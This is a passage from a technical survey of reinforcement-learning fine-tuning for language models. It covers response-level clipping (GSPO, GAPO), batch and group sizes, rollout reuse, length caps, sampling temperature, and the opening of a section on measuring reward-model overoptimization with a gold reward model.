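Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. When the choice of experts changes after an update, token ratios also jump for reasons that have little to do with the reward. Zheng and colleagues found that about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response changed after a single update in a 48-layer Qwen model. GRPO converged normally on this model only when the training code replayed the original choice of experts. They also report that some GRPO runs collapsed permanently, and that resuming from an earlier checkpoint with a carefully tuned clip range did not help.

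### Clipping whole responses

Zheng and colleagues trace GRPO's instability to its importance weights. Reweighting samples from an old policy corrects for the change in policy only on average over many samples, and GRPO has one sampled token at each position. The weights therefore add noise, which accumulates over a long response. The reward also belongs to the whole response, so GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response:

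$$s=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)}\right)^{1/|y|}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\rho_t\Big)$$

This ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. It goes into the same clipped objective, and every token gets the same weight. Without the exponent $1/|y|$, a few tokens could change the ratio drastically, and responses of different lengths would need different clip ranges.

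The clip range has to shrink because of this averaging. Suppose 40 tokens in a 2,000-token response each become 20% more likely and the rest are unchanged. The whole response is now about 1,500 times as likely, but $s$ is only 1.0037. With ε = 0.2, clipping would take effect only after the response had become about $10^{158}$ times as likely. Keeping ε = 0.2 when switching from GRPO to GSPO therefore effectively turns clipping off.

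Published response-level ranges also differ a lot. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (Jia, Wang et al., 2026) used one pair of limits for a 1.5-billion-parameter math model and a much tighter pair for a model of the same size that had already learned to reason from a larger model's solutions. The last column of the table shows what each upper limit means for the whole response.

| Run | Lower, upper range | How much likelier a 2,000-token response can become before its gradient stops |
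|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0003, 0.0004 | 2.2 times |
| Jia and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.003, 0.005 | about 21,000 times |
| Jia and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.00007, 0.0003 | 1.8 times |

Jia and colleagues attribute the tighter range to the smaller ratio drift in distilled models. The lower limits in their two setups differ by a factor of about 40, so a response-level range probably needs tuning for each model, unlike the token-level value of 0.2. Dividing by length doesn't entirely remove the dependence on length. An upper limit of 0.0004 allows a 2,000-token response to become 2.2 times as likely and a 10,000-token response about 55 times as likely.

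In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, GSPO learned faster than GRPO, whose token-level clip limits of 0.2 and 0.27 they say they tuned carefully. GSPO also clipped far more of the data, which they take as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) gives a different explanation for GSPO's success. It compared two versions on the same Qwen model. Both dropped responses whose ratio passed a limit, but only one weighted the remaining responses by their ratios. The two learning curves mostly overlapped. If this preliminary result holds up, the useful part of GSPO is the cutoff rather than the corrected weights, which makes the choice of range more important. *HISPO* (2026) points out a drawback of GSPO, which treats a whole reasoning trace as one unit. When a response passes the limit, every token in it loses its gradient,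 including those whose probability hasn't changed.

### Limits that adapt to the group

A fixed clip limit is the same for all correct responses, even when their advantages differ. With eight responses to a prompt and advantages that aren't divided by the standard deviation, a lone correct response has an advantage of 7/8, while each of seven correct ones has 1/8. The lone response therefore gets seven times the weight in the update.

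Jia and colleagues start from the same kind of exact solution as the one for the KL penalty, but measure drift from the previous policy. The best ratio for a response is then proportional to $e^{A/\lambda}$, where λ is the price of that drift, so responses with larger advantages should have more room. Their method, GAPO, sets the upper limit by the number $c$ of correct responses in a group of $k$:

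$$\varepsilon_{\text{hi}}(c)=\varepsilon_{\text{lo}}+(\varepsilon_{\text{max}}-\varepsilon_{\text{lo}})\,\frac{k-c}{k-1}$$

If the clip limit ranges from 0.003 to 0.005 and each group has eight responses, the limit is 0.005 for a single correct response, about 0.0041 for each of four correct responses, and 0.003 for each response when all eight are correct.

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three seeds per method. GAPO solved 18.0% of attempts on AIME 2024, against 16.2% for GSPO with fixed clipping limits of 0.003 and 0.005, and the 95% intervals were about half a point either way. On AMC, an easier competition, GAPO scored 1.9 points lower than the same baseline, also a statistically significant difference. The researchers expected gains to shrink on easier problems, since the method leaves the policy less room to change on prompts that the model usually gets right.

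To check that clipping was responsible, they took a fixed-limit run at step 600, when clipping became frequent, and continued it once with the fixed limit and once with an adaptive one. The adaptive branch kept its ability to solve problems at least once in 256 attempts, while the fixed branch lost some of it. This is better evidence than a comparison of final scores because both branches share their training up to step 600.

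These runs also include a cleaner test of asymmetric clipping than *DAPO*'s ablation. Raising GSPO's upper limit from 0.003 to 0.005, with the lower limit held at 0.003, improved the average on all six math benchmarks, by 1 point on AIME 2024, 2 points on AMC, and less than 0.3 points on the other four. An upper limit of 0.007 gave 15.9% on AIME 2024, slightly below the 16.2% at 0.005. Across the sweep of fixed upper limits, the AIME score stayed between 15.3% and 16.2%, so this run was not very sensitive to the upper limit once it was in roughly the right range.

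## Batch size, group size and passes over each batch

The clip range limits how far one set of rollouts can move the policy. The number of prompts per iteration ($N$) and the number of responses per prompt ($G$) determine what that set contains, and the number of passes over the batch determines how much the optimizer uses it.

### What each setting averages over

The ideal gradient would average over every prompt and every response that the policy might write. A run has only a sample, so its gradient is noisy. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of the gradient between prompts and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between responses to the same prompt, the variance of the sample average is

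$$\frac{\tau^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2}{NG}$$

More prompts shrink both terms, while more responses per prompt shrink only the second. For a fixed number of rollouts $NG$, this favors using as many prompts as possible, with one response each. PPO can do that, but GRPO needs at least two responses per prompt to form a baseline.

Small groups give noisy baselines. If the baseline for a response is the average reward of the other $G-1$ responses in its group, the variance of its advantage is $G/(G-1)$ times the variance of the reward. That factor is 2 for a group of two, 1.33 for four, 1.14 for eight and 1.07 for sixteen, so a group of eight removes most of the extra noise. GRPO's baseline also includes the response itself, which only scales each advantage by $(G-1)/G$ before any standardization.

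Extra passes add no prompts and no responses, so they leave both variance terms unchanged.

### What "batch size" counts

"Batch size" can mean the number of prompts in an iteration, the number of responses in an iteration, or the number of responses used for one optimizer step, and some software counts any of these per GPU. The meaning can change within a single paper. In InstructGPT, the reward model's batch size of 64 is the number of prompts, each with several ranked responses, while the PPO batch size of 512 is the number of responses.

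For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on runs with verifiable rewards, mostly on math problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. Their usual batch was 768 responses, 16 for each of 48 prompts. Their largest run almost certainly used 2,048 responses per step. They describe it as having a "batch size of 2048 prompts", which would be 32,768 responses, but they also call their larger batches 2.5 times the usual size.

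Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *GuirlVG*, trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, to find the right place to click in a screenshot. They list a batch size of 4 and six GPUs, which could mean 4 or 24 prompts per step. Their final version peaked at about step 1,300 and used 5,200 examples, so each step had 4 prompts.

| Run | Stated batch size | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Responses per optimizer step |
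|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, PPO | 512 | 512 | 1 | 64 |
| Khatri and colleagues, usual run | 768 | 48 | 16 | 768 |
| Khatri and colleagues, largest run | 2,048 | 128 | 16 | 2,048 |
| Kang and colleagues | 4 | 4 | 6 | 24 |

The last column is the one to compare when asking how noisy each step is.

### Groups whose responses all score alike

Suppose the reward is pass or fail and each response to a prompt passes with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $G$ responses pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. In either case every advantage is zero, so the chance that a group teaches the policy nothing about the reward is

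$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate on the prompt | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% or 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0 |

The formula uses the pass rate for a single prompt, so applying it to an average over prompts can understate the share of uninformative groups. A policy that passes half of all attempts might pass 99% of the time on half the prompts and 1% on the rest. With groups of eight, 92% of its groups would then be uninformative, compared with the 0.8% the formula gives for a 50% pass rate.

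These percentages overstate the loss from small groups. At a 10% pass rate, 512 responses contain about 51 correct ones whether they form 128 groups of four or 32 groups of sixteen. A correct response is wasted only if the rest of its group is also correct, which happens 0.1% of the time with groups of four. The uninformative groups consist almost entirely of failures, so they waste sampling time but few correct answers.

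Uninformative groups can affect training if they stay in the loss. They count in the average, so they dilute the gradient from the other groups by an amount that changes from batch to batch. If the loss includes a KL penalty, they also pull the policy toward the reference model. Khatri and colleagues found that dropping these groups raised the final pass rate in an early version of their recipe, where permanently removing prompts that the policy already solved at least 90% of the time also helped. In the finished recipe, keeping uninformative groups had little effect on the final pass rate and mainly changed how quickly the run reached it.

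Replacing uninformative prompts with new ones gave the largest gain in DAPO's ablation. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* found no benefit with groups of eight. Accuracy peaked at about step 75 and then fell behind the run without replacement, and each step took over 25% longer. The two results may not conflict, because the second paper describes redrawing samples for a prompt until its group contains both correct and incorrect answers, whereas DAPO discards the prompt.

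### How large a batch

For InstructGPT, OpenAI tried PPO batches of 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 responses on the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, with pretraining updates mixed in. A batch of 512 did best in human evaluations. OpenAI then kept the batch at 512 and tried minibatches of 8, 16, 32 and 64. A minibatch of 32 did slightly better than 64, but the final models used 64 because it used the GPUs more fully.

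Both best values lie inside the range tested, which is some evidence against the extremes, but the paper reports no scores for these tests. It also does not mention retuning the learning rate for each batch size, so 512 may be the best batch size only at the learning rate used.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, started PPO with a batch size of 64 and added improvements one at a time. For dialogue, they used a 7-billion-parameter policy and a learned reward. For two sets of competitive programming problems, APPS and CodeContest, they used a 34-billion-parameter policy and a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. For programming, the table gives the percentage of problems solved within the stated number of attempts.

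| Task | Before PPO | PPO, batch of 64 | Plus normalized advantages | Plus a larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (score from a separate reward model) | 0.532 | 0.706 | 0.716 | 0.716 |
| APPS, introductory, 5 attempts | 38.6 | 18.0 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| APPS, competition, 5 attempts | 3.9 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| CodeContest, 10 attempts | 0.9 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| CodeContest, 1,000 attempts | 12.0 | 7.7 | 15.4 | 19.6 |

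The larger batch helped most on programming and did not help on dialogue, probably because rewards are rare in programming. If 2% of programs pass, a batch of 64 contains about one passing program on average, and 27% of batches contain none. A batch of 512 contains about ten. A learned reward gives every response its own score, so even a small batch is informative.

In Xu and colleagues' results on introductory APPS problems, normalizing the advantages added 20 points and the larger batch added 4, which doesn't quite support their claim that the larger batch was the most significant change. The order of the changes may affect these gains, since they never enlarged the batch without normalization. The CodeContest scores are also coarse. They all fit a test of 117 problems, in which case the fall from 6.8% to 5.1% is a difference of two problems, from eight to six.

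The benefit of a large batch can take a long time to appear. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to each run's pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems to estimate the maximum it was approaching.

| Responses per step | Estimated ceiling | GPU-hours to reach half the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |

Three identical runs at a batch size of 768 gave a margin of error of 0.02 on the ceiling. The difference between 512 and 768 is well within that margin, but the gain at 2,048 exceeds it. On the fitted curves, the 768 run has made 97% of its eventual gain after 16,000 GPU-hours, and the 2,048 run only about 66%, so a sweep that stopped at that point would probably have picked 768. Smaller batches also stalled on outside benchmarks while their scores on the held-out problems kept rising, so the held-out curve understates their disadvantage.

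### More prompts or more responses?

Khatri and colleagues also varied the group size while holding the batch at 768 responses. Groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32 gave estimated ceilings of 0.585, 0.610, 0.590 and 0.595. These show no trend, and their spread is barely larger than the margin of error. They conclude that group size is a secondary choice at this batch size, though it might matter more with batches above 2,000 responses.

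A short calculation makes the flat result unsurprising. They did not divide advantages by each group's standard deviation, and for rewards of 0 and 1 the expected sum of squared advantages over $M$ responses is then

$$M\,p(1-p)\,\frac{G-1}{G}$$

Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 raises the last factor only slightly, from 0.875 to 0.97, and reduces the number of prompts in the batch from 96 to 24.

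The $G/(G-1)$ factor for baseline noise changes faster below about eight responses. In *Comparative Analysis*, GRPO on the Countdown game did better with groups of four than with groups of two, but only marginally better with eight than with four, which fits this rule. But the larger groups also needed more computation per step, which suggests that the number of prompts stayed the same and the total number of responses grew. Some of the gain from two to four may therefore come from having twice as much data.

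### A drop from six to eight

Kang and colleagues report the opposite result. With four prompts per step, accuracy on ScreenSpot, a test of finding the right element on a screen, was 87.4% with groups of six and 83.9% with groups of eight. In theory, groups of eight should be slightly better, because if 80% of responses succeed, 17% of groups of eight are uninformative, compared with 26% of groups of six.

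The 3.5-point gap is probably not due to the choice of test questions, because it exceeds two standard errors on any test with more than about 800 questions. It could still be due to variation between training runs, since the paper reports only one score per setting. If the standard deviation across seeds were more than about 1.2 points, a gap of this size between two single runs would be within two standard deviations of the difference.

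Two runs in the same paper happen to test this. One had β = 0 and scored 84.7%. The other had β = $10^{-6}$, multiplied by a factor that never exceeds 1, and scored 77.5%. A penalty that small is practically zero, so the two runs should have behaved almost identically, yet their scores differ by 7.2 points. Kang and colleagues take the lower score as a sign that β was too small, but the run with β = 0 scored higher. Chance or instability in training can apparently move a score by twice the drop they attribute to group size.

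Six was also the group size used while choosing the reward function and β, so the other settings may favor it. The result is weak evidence that eight is worse than six and shouldn't deter anyone from trying larger groups. The finding that cutting the batch from four prompts to one lowered performance by 0.9 points is similarly weak evidence against smaller batches.

### Trading group size against β and the learning rate

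Noise from small groups moves the weights in directions that don't increase reward but still add to the KL divergence. A KL penalty opposes that drift, and larger groups produce less of it. In *Comparative Analysis*, models trained with smaller groups drifted further from the reference model. A run with DAPO's loss, groups of two and no KL penalty had very large gradients, shorter responses and poor accuracy.

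Raising β can make up for a small group only to a limited extent. In the same experiments, GRPO accuracy was best with β values of 0.0075 and 0.01. Smaller values brought no improvement, and 0.04 was clearly worse. DeepSeekMath used 0.04 with groups of 64.

Group size may partly explain the different β values. The penalty still acts on uninformative groups, so the same β has more effect when groups are small. With standardized advantages and a 10% pass rate, the reward part of the expected gradient is about 60% as large with groups of four as with groups of sixteen, so a given β has about 1.7 times as much weight relative to the reward. The two papers also used different models and tasks, which may contribute to the difference.

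A higher learning rate, η, can offset a larger number of responses per optimizer step, $M$. Because Adam keeps each step at about η, the useful part of a step grows with $\sqrt{M}$ when noise dominates, and the rest is random movement. With a fixed total number of rollouts, quadrupling $M$ doubles the useful progress per step but leaves a quarter as many steps, so total progress halves. Doubling η restores that progress. It also returns the random movement, which grows with the number of steps times η², to its earlier level. When noise dominates, a batch four times larger with double the learning rate therefore gives roughly the same run.

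A sweep that compares batch sizes at a fixed learning rate is therefore partly comparing learning rates, and a larger batch will tend to look slow in a short run. Modest changes need little adjustment. Going from six responses per prompt to eight would call for a learning rate about 15% higher, so a mismatched rate is unlikely to explain the drop in the screenshot study. The rule breaks down once the gradient is accurate enough that more data adds little, or once η passes the point where runs diverge.

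### Several passes over the same rollouts

The case for reusing rollouts is that sampling takes most of the compute. Khatri and colleagues typically used 80 GPUs, 64 to generate responses and 16 to update the policy. If that split reflects the compute each task needs, a second pass over each batch would add about 20% to the compute for a run, while doubling the number of rollouts would add 100%.

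A second pass over the same batch adds no new information. If a response reached the right answer through bad reasoning, every pass reinforces that reasoning again. When the whole batch is one minibatch, successive steps point in nearly the same direction, so four passes act roughly like one pass at four times the learning rate until the clip range takes effect. Learning rates are therefore hard to compare without knowing the number of steps per batch. Huang and colleagues' rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ is six times the $5\times10^{-7}$ that Khatri and colleagues used, but with four steps per batch instead of one, it could move the policy up to 24 times as far per batch.

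Splitting a batch into minibatches makes some samples stale even when none are reused. With one pass over eight minibatches, the optimizer uses each response once, but the last step uses responses that the policy wrote seven updates earlier. InstructGPT tested minibatch sizes of 32 and 8 without reuse, which meant 16 and 64 steps per batch, and 16 steps gave the better result.

Khatri and colleagues tested staleness more directly with a system that writes responses continuously while the policy trains. They limited how many updates the policy could run ahead of the model writing the responses, and limits of four and eight worked equally well. Generating enough responses for eight updates at once and then training on them reached a similar performance ceiling but took longer, because GPUs sat idle between the two phases.

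Responses that are several updates old therefore seem to do little harm at a learning rate as low as $5\times10^{-7}$. This does not show that using them twice is safe, or that they are harmless at higher rates. Comparing two passes over 512 responses with one pass over 1,024, with the same minibatch size, learning rate and total number of optimizer steps, would isolate the effect of reuse.

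## Response length and sampling temperature

Two further settings affect the rollouts themselves: the cap on response length, which can decide a response's score, and the sampling temperature.

### The end-token rule

A language model ends a response by producing a special end token. If it reaches the length cap first, the response is cut off, and a learned reward model's score for it may be meaningless. The reward model of Huang and colleagues learned to score a summary only at its end token, so its output at any other token has no defined meaning. In practice, that output was almost always negative.

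Their summarization runs deal with this as follows:

1. The policy always samples 53 tokens, the length of the longest reference summary, even if it produces an end token along the way.
2. The program discards everything after the first end token and passes the rest to the reward model.
3. If there is no end token, the program skips the reward model's score and assigns −1.

Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's original code did the same, because its summaries always ended within the limit. In their reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 story-continuation tasks, they describe a similar rule that gave −1 to any continuation without a period between tokens 16 and 24.

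Scoring unfinished responses at −1 teaches the policy to stop in time only if finished responses usually score higher. On the validation data, −1 was about 1.9, 1.4 and 3.0 standard deviations below the average score at the three model sizes, so it was normally a penalty. But in one worked example, the largest reward model gave −3.4 to the supervised model's complete summary and −1.7 to the human-written one, so an unfinished response to that post would have outscored both. Anyone using −1 with another reward model should check where it falls among that model's scores.

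The rule also works only if some responses end. Many projects use the end token as the padding token. Supervised training ignores padding, so it ignores the end token too, and the model never learns to stop. If every response to a prompt then runs to the cap, they all score −1, and the policy can't learn from the differences between them.

### Reasoning that runs out of room

With a verifiable reward, a response cut off at the length cap usually contains no final answer, so the checker marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound. Suppose a model's short and long solutions to a problem would be correct equally often, but only the long ones hit the cap. Short solutions then earn more reward on average, and each update makes the openings of long ones less likely.

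The truncation rate, the share of responses that hit the cap, indicates how strong this pressure could be. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured it for a fixed model during evaluation. At a cap of 256 tokens, 59.2% of responses were cut off and accuracy was 51.6%. At 512 tokens, 3.0% were cut off and accuracy was 92.0%, and raising the cap to 1,024 added only 1.1 points of accuracy. Since only 40.8% of responses finished at the 256-token cap, at least 10.8% of all responses were counted as correct despite being cut off. A training reward at that cap would depend partly on how early each response stated its answer.

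Training runs often start with a noticeable truncation rate. *PAEC* (2026) capped responses at 3,072 tokens because of limited compute, and about a tenth of them hit the cap at the start. The rate did not rise later in training, but the paper leaves a systematic study of longer caps to future work. In *GlyphBench* (2026), reinforcement learning cut the truncation rate at a 32,000-token evaluation cap from 22.6% to 6.5% and the average length from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700, while accuracy rose. Responses can therefore get shorter because the policy improves as well as because the cap pushes length down.

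*DAPO* treats cut-off responses as a source of reward noise. Its plain GRPO run gave them the lowest score, and leaving them out of the loss brought the second-largest gain in its ablation. Later versions added a gradual penalty:

$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{up to 16,384 tokens}\\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-|y|}{4{,}096} & \text{from there to 20,480 tokens}\end{cases}$$

The length penalty is added to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5, and one that finishes right at the cap earns 0, which is still more than a short wrong answer earns. This rewards the policy for finishing sooner while still scoring correct answers above wrong ones.

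Leaving out long responses worked much less well with a learned reward. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets and tried replacing responses over a length threshold with others from the same batch. On two datasets, the reward then did not rise at all. On the third, WebGPT's long-form questions, answers averaged 127 tokens instead of 230, but most of the reward gain disappeared. The reward models strongly preferred longer text, and on WebGPT only 2% of the ordinary PPO gain came from anything other than length. Removing long responses therefore removed most of what PPO was learning from, whereas the responses removed in *DAPO* had been getting a misleading score.

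### Raising the cap in stages

Some developers start with a tight cap and raise it when responses grow. The tight cap discourages repetitive text early on, and the looser one leaves room for longer reasoning once the policy can use it. The best-known example is DeepScaleR, for which Luo, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length. The model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, gives these figures:

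| Cap (tokens) | Training steps | Responses per step | AIME 2024 score, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | to 1,040 | 1,024 | 22.9 to 33 |
| 16,000 | 1,040 to 1,520 | 2,048 | 33 to 43 |
| 24,000 | from 1,520 | 2,048 | 38 to 43 |

The ten-point gain at 16,000 tokens can't be attributed to the cap alone, because the group size doubled from 8 to 16 at the same step. The last stage also starts five points (one and a half AIME problems) below the end of the one before, and the card gives no reason for the drop. The starting model scored 28.8 in Luo and colleagues' final evaluation but 22.9 at the start of training, and the tight cap may explain some of the gap.

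Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, started from the same model and deliberately kept the cap at about 8,000 tokens for seven successive runs. Responses first became shorter, then grew longer as validation scores improved. When they raised the cap to 16,000 in the eighth run, the model adapted quickly, but scores on hard math such as AIME improved only marginally, with larger gains in other domains. This looks like a much weaker result than DeepScaleR's, but the comparison is little evidence about the effect of the cap, because DeepScaleR raised the group size along with the cap, while Liu and colleagues halved it from 32 to 16.

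The best length for each stage is also uncertain. NVIDIA's *GRPO on DeepScaler*, a guide to reproducing the recipe, trains for 240 steps with a cap of 8,000 tokens, 290 at 16,000 and 50 at 24,000. DeepScaleR, by contrast, trained for more than twice as long at the first cap as at the second. None of these projects compared a staged schedule with a single cap at the same group size and number of responses.

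A higher length cap doesn't help if the extra length is useless. In Liu and colleagues' third run, responses suddenly became longer because the policy repeated its answer and never produced an end token. They added a penalty for responses that don't terminate, which shortened responses modestly.

### Cutting length on purpose

A length limit can also be part of the developer's goal. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 only if the answer is correct and the response is within a fixed number of tokens. The threshold works like a cap, and the developer accepts that it pushes the model toward shorter responses.

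*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) applies length pressure more selectively. When every response to a prompt is correct, the advantages are all zero, so nothing stops the responses from growing. In these groups, the method truncates extreme length outliers and scores them again. If a truncated response in a group of eight now fails, it gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the other seven get about +0.4. The paper describes its threshold as similar to a three-sigma rule. A strict three-sigma rule would need a group of at least eleven, because no response in a smaller group can be more than three standard deviations from the group's mean length.

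### Length, β and the loss

When the code sums the KL penalty over a response's tokens and subtracts it from the reward, the same β penalizes long responses more. With β = 0.05 and a drift of 0.01 nats per token, a 53-token summary loses about 0.03 reward points and a 1,000-token answer loses 0.5. GRPO's usual loss averages the penalty over each response's tokens, so the penalty doesn't grow with length.

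Singhal and colleagues tripled β from 0.04 to 0.12 to test whether a larger value limits length. On WebGPT, average length fell from 230 tokens to 120, close to the supervised model's 100, and average reward fell from 0.25 to −0.06. On the other two datasets, average length barely changed, going from 257 to 250 tokens and from 94 to 97. PPO did not converge with values above 0.12. Raising β is thus an unreliable way to control length, and it also lowers reward.

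How the loss averages over tokens matters more for GRPO. The original version averages within each response and then across responses. If a group contains a correct response of 1,000 tokens and a wrong one of 9,000, each response gets half the weight, so the loss pushes each token in the wrong response down only a ninth as hard as it pushes up each token in the correct one. The loss therefore penalizes long failures less per token than short ones, which can gradually make failures longer. Verma credits Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant, with finding and removing a length-inflation bias.

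*DAPO* weights every token equally instead, so the 9,000-token response accounts for 90% of the loss. Its developers had seen that very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, and that the original averaging let length and entropy grow unhealthily. The change improved the score only slightly, but they report that it made training more stable and the growth in length steadier. However, a few very long responses can dominate an update.

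### What temperature changes

Sampling divides the logits by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. The table shows the effect when the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. The last column gives the rarer token's importance ratio when the rollout is sampled at the temperature shown but the trainer computes the token's probability at temperature 1.

| Sampling temperature | Common token | Rarer token | Ratio for the rarer token |
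|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 94.0% | 6.0% | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 86.2% | 13.8% | 0.7 |

If a response involves 100 choices between two tokens that have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, the model picks the rarer token about 14 times at a temperature of 1.2 but only two or three times at 0.6. Responses to the same prompt are more alike at 0.6, so under GRPO more groups are likely to be all correct or all wrong.

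If the trainer uses a different temperature from the sampler, the ratios can be far from 1 before the policy has changed. At a sampling temperature of 0.6, the rarer token's ratio of 4.0 is well outside a clip range of 0.2. The token gets no reward gradient if its advantage is positive, and four times the usual weight if its advantage is negative. Recomputing the old probabilities at the trainer's temperature brings the ratios back to 1, but this only hides the mismatch, because the rollouts still came from another distribution.

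OpenAI's 2019 code avoided the problem by scaling the logits in the trainer as it did during sampling. When Huang and colleagues left out the trainer's scaling in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

### A cooler sampler for stale rollouts

A mismatch between sampling and training temperatures can help if the trainer corrects for it. Pan (2026), in *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on grade-school math and refreshed the sampling model only once every 96 to 288 updates. The trainer used temperature 1 and weighted each token by its importance ratio, capped at 2.

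With a refresh every 192 updates and sampling at temperature 1, three runs reached about 81% accuracy, collapsed just before the refresh, and ended at 61%, 59% and 47%. Three matching runs sampled at 0.8 stayed stable and ended at 85% to 86%. Sampling at the lower temperature produced fewer unlikely tokens, whose probabilities drift fastest, so the gap between the two models grew more slowly. Lowering the learning rate also prevented the collapse, but those runs ended three to seven points lower.

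The sampling software has to record each token's probability under the cooled distribution. In the two-token example at temperature 0.8, the rarer token should get a weight of 1.7. If the software records the original 10% instead, the weight is 1 and the cooling goes uncorrected. Pan notes that the software records the original probability by default. All three runs with cooling and no correction collapsed, even with a refresh every 96 updates.

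Lowering the sampling temperature also reduced truncation. About a third of the way into the first cycle, 14% to 16% of responses from the cooled 1.5-billion-parameter runs hit the 512-token cap, compared with 25% at temperature 1. Two uncooled runs of a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed, after which 84% to 95% of their responses hit the cap. A rising truncation rate can therefore be a sign of a damaged policy, which raising the cap would not fix.

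Lowering the temperature helped only within a fairly narrow range of refresh intervals. With a refresh every 96 updates, it made almost no difference to final accuracy. With a refresh every 288, training was unstable at every temperature tested, and 0.6 was no better than 0.8. All the runs used one model family and lasted 300 updates.

### Does a higher temperature help?

When the sampler is up to date, the best evidence favors higher temperatures. Liu and colleagues compared 0.6 and 1.2. At 0.6, both the reward and the AIME 2024 score fell early in training. At 1.2, the reward started lower but rose steadily and overtook the reward at 0.6. Higher temperatures also did better late in training. They caution that this may depend on the model, and a high temperature delayed the loss of entropy but did not prevent it.

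Their result needs some care to apply. They trained with the library verl, which according to Pan uses one temperature for both sampling and training, so they optimized the model's output distribution at a temperature of 1.2. Their benchmarks sampled at 0.6, which doubles the log odds between any two tokens.

Other results also suggest that no single value is best:

- *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), on GRPO for coding models, found that 0.6 can make training fail while Qwen-3 stayed stable at 1.8. Training failed when the initial variety of the outputs was below the level it would normally settle at. Starting low and then raising the temperature beat a constant value.
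- *TGRL* (2026) found that raising the temperature for all responses added only 0.5 points of average accuracy at 14 billion parameters and 1.1 at 32 billion. Mixing temperatures within each group raised it from 67.0% to 68.2% and from 66.2% to 67.8%.
- *Technical Report* (2025), on models for the Q programming language, suggests that values up to 0.8 may help early exploration and that much higher ones harm stability.
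- *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) trained at 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 and found that both too much and too little randomness made good rollouts less likely.

The coding result may explain the disagreement. A low temperature can work for a model whose answers already vary widely, while a model that starts out repetitive may need a high one. Measuring how much the starting model's responses differ at a few temperatures takes little compute compared with a training run and would give a better starting value than someone else's setting.

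Much current work still sets temperature by habit. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) describes 1.0 as the default in most work with verifiable rewards. These temperature comparisons all used verifiable rewards, so they give little guidance for PPO with a learned reward model. In that setting, Huang and colleagues used 0.7 and InstructGPT used 1.0 without reporting a comparison.

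## Settings that govern overoptimization and lost capabilities

The learning rate, KL coefficient, clip range and number of training steps all affect how far the policy moves from its starting point. Overoptimization tends to grow with that distance, and so does the alignment tax, an unintended loss of abilities such as translation or reading comprehension. Nearly all the evidence on both comes from training against learned rewards.

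### A gold model in place of human raters

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of responses at many points in many runs, and collecting enough human judgments would cost too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which was not used in the optimization.

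They optimized with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n needs no training, and its KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, or about 5.9 nats for $n=1{,}000$.

One test prompt asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 1,000 was about a tornado and scored 0.90 and −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and scored 0.95 and 0.55. The gold model rated the pothole response above the correct answer, so it too is an imperfect substitute for people.

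Over many prompts, the gold score rises at first and then falls. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the curves that fit best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

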